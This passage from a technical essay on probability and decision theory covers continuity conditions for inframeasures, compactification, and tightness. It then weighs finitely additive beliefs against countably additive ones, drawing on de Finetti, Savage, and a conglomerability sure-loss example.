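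Appel's proofs run to 115 pages and are available only on request, but Nendel and Delbaen prove most of the equivalence in two openly available papers. Nendel shows that for concave monotone functionals, strict continuity is equivalent to continuity from below and to a condition very similar to the first on the list. Delbaen proves that it is also equivalent to compactness, for every c, of the set of measures whose smallest constant is at most c. Nendel also shows that a monotone functional is strictly continuous if it respects the limits of all strictly convergent sequences. Appel had worried that this might fail, because the strict topology does not come from a metric unless X is compact. Neither paper proves Appel's further results, such as his version of Prokhorov's theorem for sets of inframeasures.

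### Choosing a repair

One option is to make the space compact by adding points. All the earlier theorems then apply, but only to functions that extend continuously to the new points. If we add one point to the natural numbers, these functions are the convergent sequences. The new points also need an interpretation. For example, the earlier button is worth 1 − 2⁻ⁿ if first pressed at step n. If we list only the press times and add ∞, continuity gives ∞ the value 1, making it the best option. But an agent cannot press at time ∞, and never pressing is worth 0.

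Requiring only continuity from above keeps the original space and allows complete ignorance as a hypothesis, but a worst belief may not exist. For example, the infimum of f(n) = 1/n is 0, but every belief gives f a positive expectation. This doesn't matter if only the worst-case value is needed. Arguments that use a worst belief need the stronger condition. Delbaen proves that under this condition, for every f, some measure attains the optimum.

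Tightness restores worst beliefs and convergent subsequences, but the modeller has to bound the tails in advance. An upper bound on the mean waiting time is enough, but assuming only that the wait is finite is not. Appel's definition of an inframeasure on a Polish space requires strict continuity, so it excludes complete ignorance about a natural number, although it allows ignorance with a growing penalty. Requiring strict continuity seems the best default for a theory that relies on limits of hypotheses. If a hypothesis is representable but not tight, it is better to use it with the weaker guarantees than to invent a bound on its tails.

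The remaining option is to give up countable additivity. Finitely additive beliefs always have limit points, because the positive normalised functionals on C_b(X) form a compact set by the Banach–Alaoglu theorem. On the natural numbers, this is equivalent to adding enough points for every bounded sequence to extend continuously. The resulting Stone–Čech compactification is compact but not metrizable, and the sequence 1, 2, 3, … has no subsequence that converges there.

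### The case for finitely additive beliefs

Bruno de Finetti thought that any property required of all probabilities needs a proof. Regazzini (2012), in *The origins of de Finetti's critique of countable additivity*, explains how de Finetti derived finite additivity from betting. A person's probabilities are the prices at which she will buy or sell bets of any size, and they are coherent if no finite combination of bets is certain to lose her money. Coherence implies finite additivity, but not countable additivity. Any coherent set of prices also extends to every larger class of events, so every event can have a probability.

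Countable additivity also excludes some beliefs that seem reasonable. Someone with no reason to favour any natural number over another may want to give each the same probability. Countable additivity makes this impossible and requires some finite set to have a probability of at least 99%. A finitely additive belief can give each number probability 0 and the even numbers probability ½. To construct one, take the fraction of the numbers from 1 to n that belong to a set, let n → ∞, and extend the result to the sets for which this limit does not exist. This gives a uniform distribution on all the natural numbers, which answers the objection in *On rereading Savage* (2021) that finite additivity may not help here because a uniform distribution still needs a finite collection.

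In his 1930 reply to de Finetti, Maurice Fréchet agreed that countable additivity does not follow from finite additivity, but he wanted to make it part of the definition of probability and leave some events without a probability, as in measure theory. De Finetti answered that probability already has a meaning, so a convention could not settle whether it is countably additive. L. J. Savage, whose axioms for rational choice also yield only finite additivity, wrote that he knew of "no argument leading to the requirement of countable additivity".

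One of de Finetti's examples shows how little a finite record can help settle this dispute. Someone draws a time N from the uniform distribution on the natural numbers, then records fair coin flips before time N, a 1 at N, and 0s forever after. N exceeds any given number with probability 1, so every finite initial string has the same probability as under the fair coin. But the sequence is certain to contain only finitely many 1s, so the long-run frequency of 1s is 0 instead of ½. On the compact space of binary sequences, this belief and the fair-coin measure give every continuous function the same expectation, and they differ only on events that no finite record can settle.

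The best modern argument for finite additivity comes from decision theory. Schervish, Seidenfeld and colleagues (2019), in *What finite-additivity can add to decision theory*, allow both priors and randomised choices to be finitely additive. They prove that every decision problem whose losses are bounded below then has a minimax rule (one with the smallest worst-case expected loss) and a least favourable prior, even if the loss is not continuous and the set of actions is not compact.

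In their example, a forecaster gives an event probability p and its complement 1 − p. Her loss is the sum of the two squared errors, plus ½ for each forecast on the wrong side of ½. Forecasting exactly ½ gives a loss of 1 either way. Forecasting slightly above ½ gives a loss of about 0.5 if the event occurs and about 1.5 if it does not. Suppose she wants an expected loss of at most 0.75 if the event occurs, and as small a loss as possible otherwise. By choosing at random between ½ and a number slightly above it, she can bring the second loss as close to 1.25 as she likes, but no countably additive randomisation reaches 1.25. She can reach it with a finitely additive randomisation that forecasts exactly ½ with probability ½ and otherwise draws p from a distribution that gives probability 1 to every interval (½, ½ + ε).

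No number lies in all these intervals, so it is unclear how she could carry out this choice. In the button problem, if an agent draws its press time from a finitely additive distribution that gives each time probability 0, the expected value is exactly 1. But if it randomises step by step with the corresponding probabilities, it has probability 0 of pressing at every step, so it never presses and gets 0. With countable additivity, the two ways of randomising would be equivalent. The existence theorem is correct, but an agent may not be able to follow the rule it provides.

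### The reply from countable additivity

A belief is conglomerable if the probability of an event always lies within the range of its conditional probabilities given the cells of a partition. *Conformal Prediction = Bayes?* (2025) notes that every countably additive belief is conglomerable, while a finitely additive one may not be, and may then be open to a sure loss from countably many bets.

Suppose an agent believes that two natural numbers, m and n, come from independent uniform distributions. By symmetry, it gives m < n probability ½ (a tie has probability 0). But once it learns m, it gives m < n probability 1, whatever m is, because only finitely many values of n are less than or equal to m. We can therefore buy a bet from the agent for 0.5 that pays 1 if m < n. We then tell the agent m and sell the bet back for 0.99, so it is certain to lose 0.49.

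De Finetti would not count this as incoherence. Planning the trade in advance requires a separate conditional bet for each value of m, and his criterion covers only finite combinations. He restricted it this way because the total gain from infinitely many bets may have no clear meaning. But in this example only one of the conditional bets takes effect, and the gain is a sum of two payments.

The agent could avoid the loss by refusing to trade after learning m, but then its new probabilities would no longer guide its choices. It could also refuse the first trade because it foresees the second. But if it learned n instead, it would give the same event probability 0, so the price it should accept now would depend on which number it expects to see first. For an agent that has to act on its beliefs as observations arrive, this is a strong reason to keep countable additivity, even though de Finetti's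 coherence does not require it.
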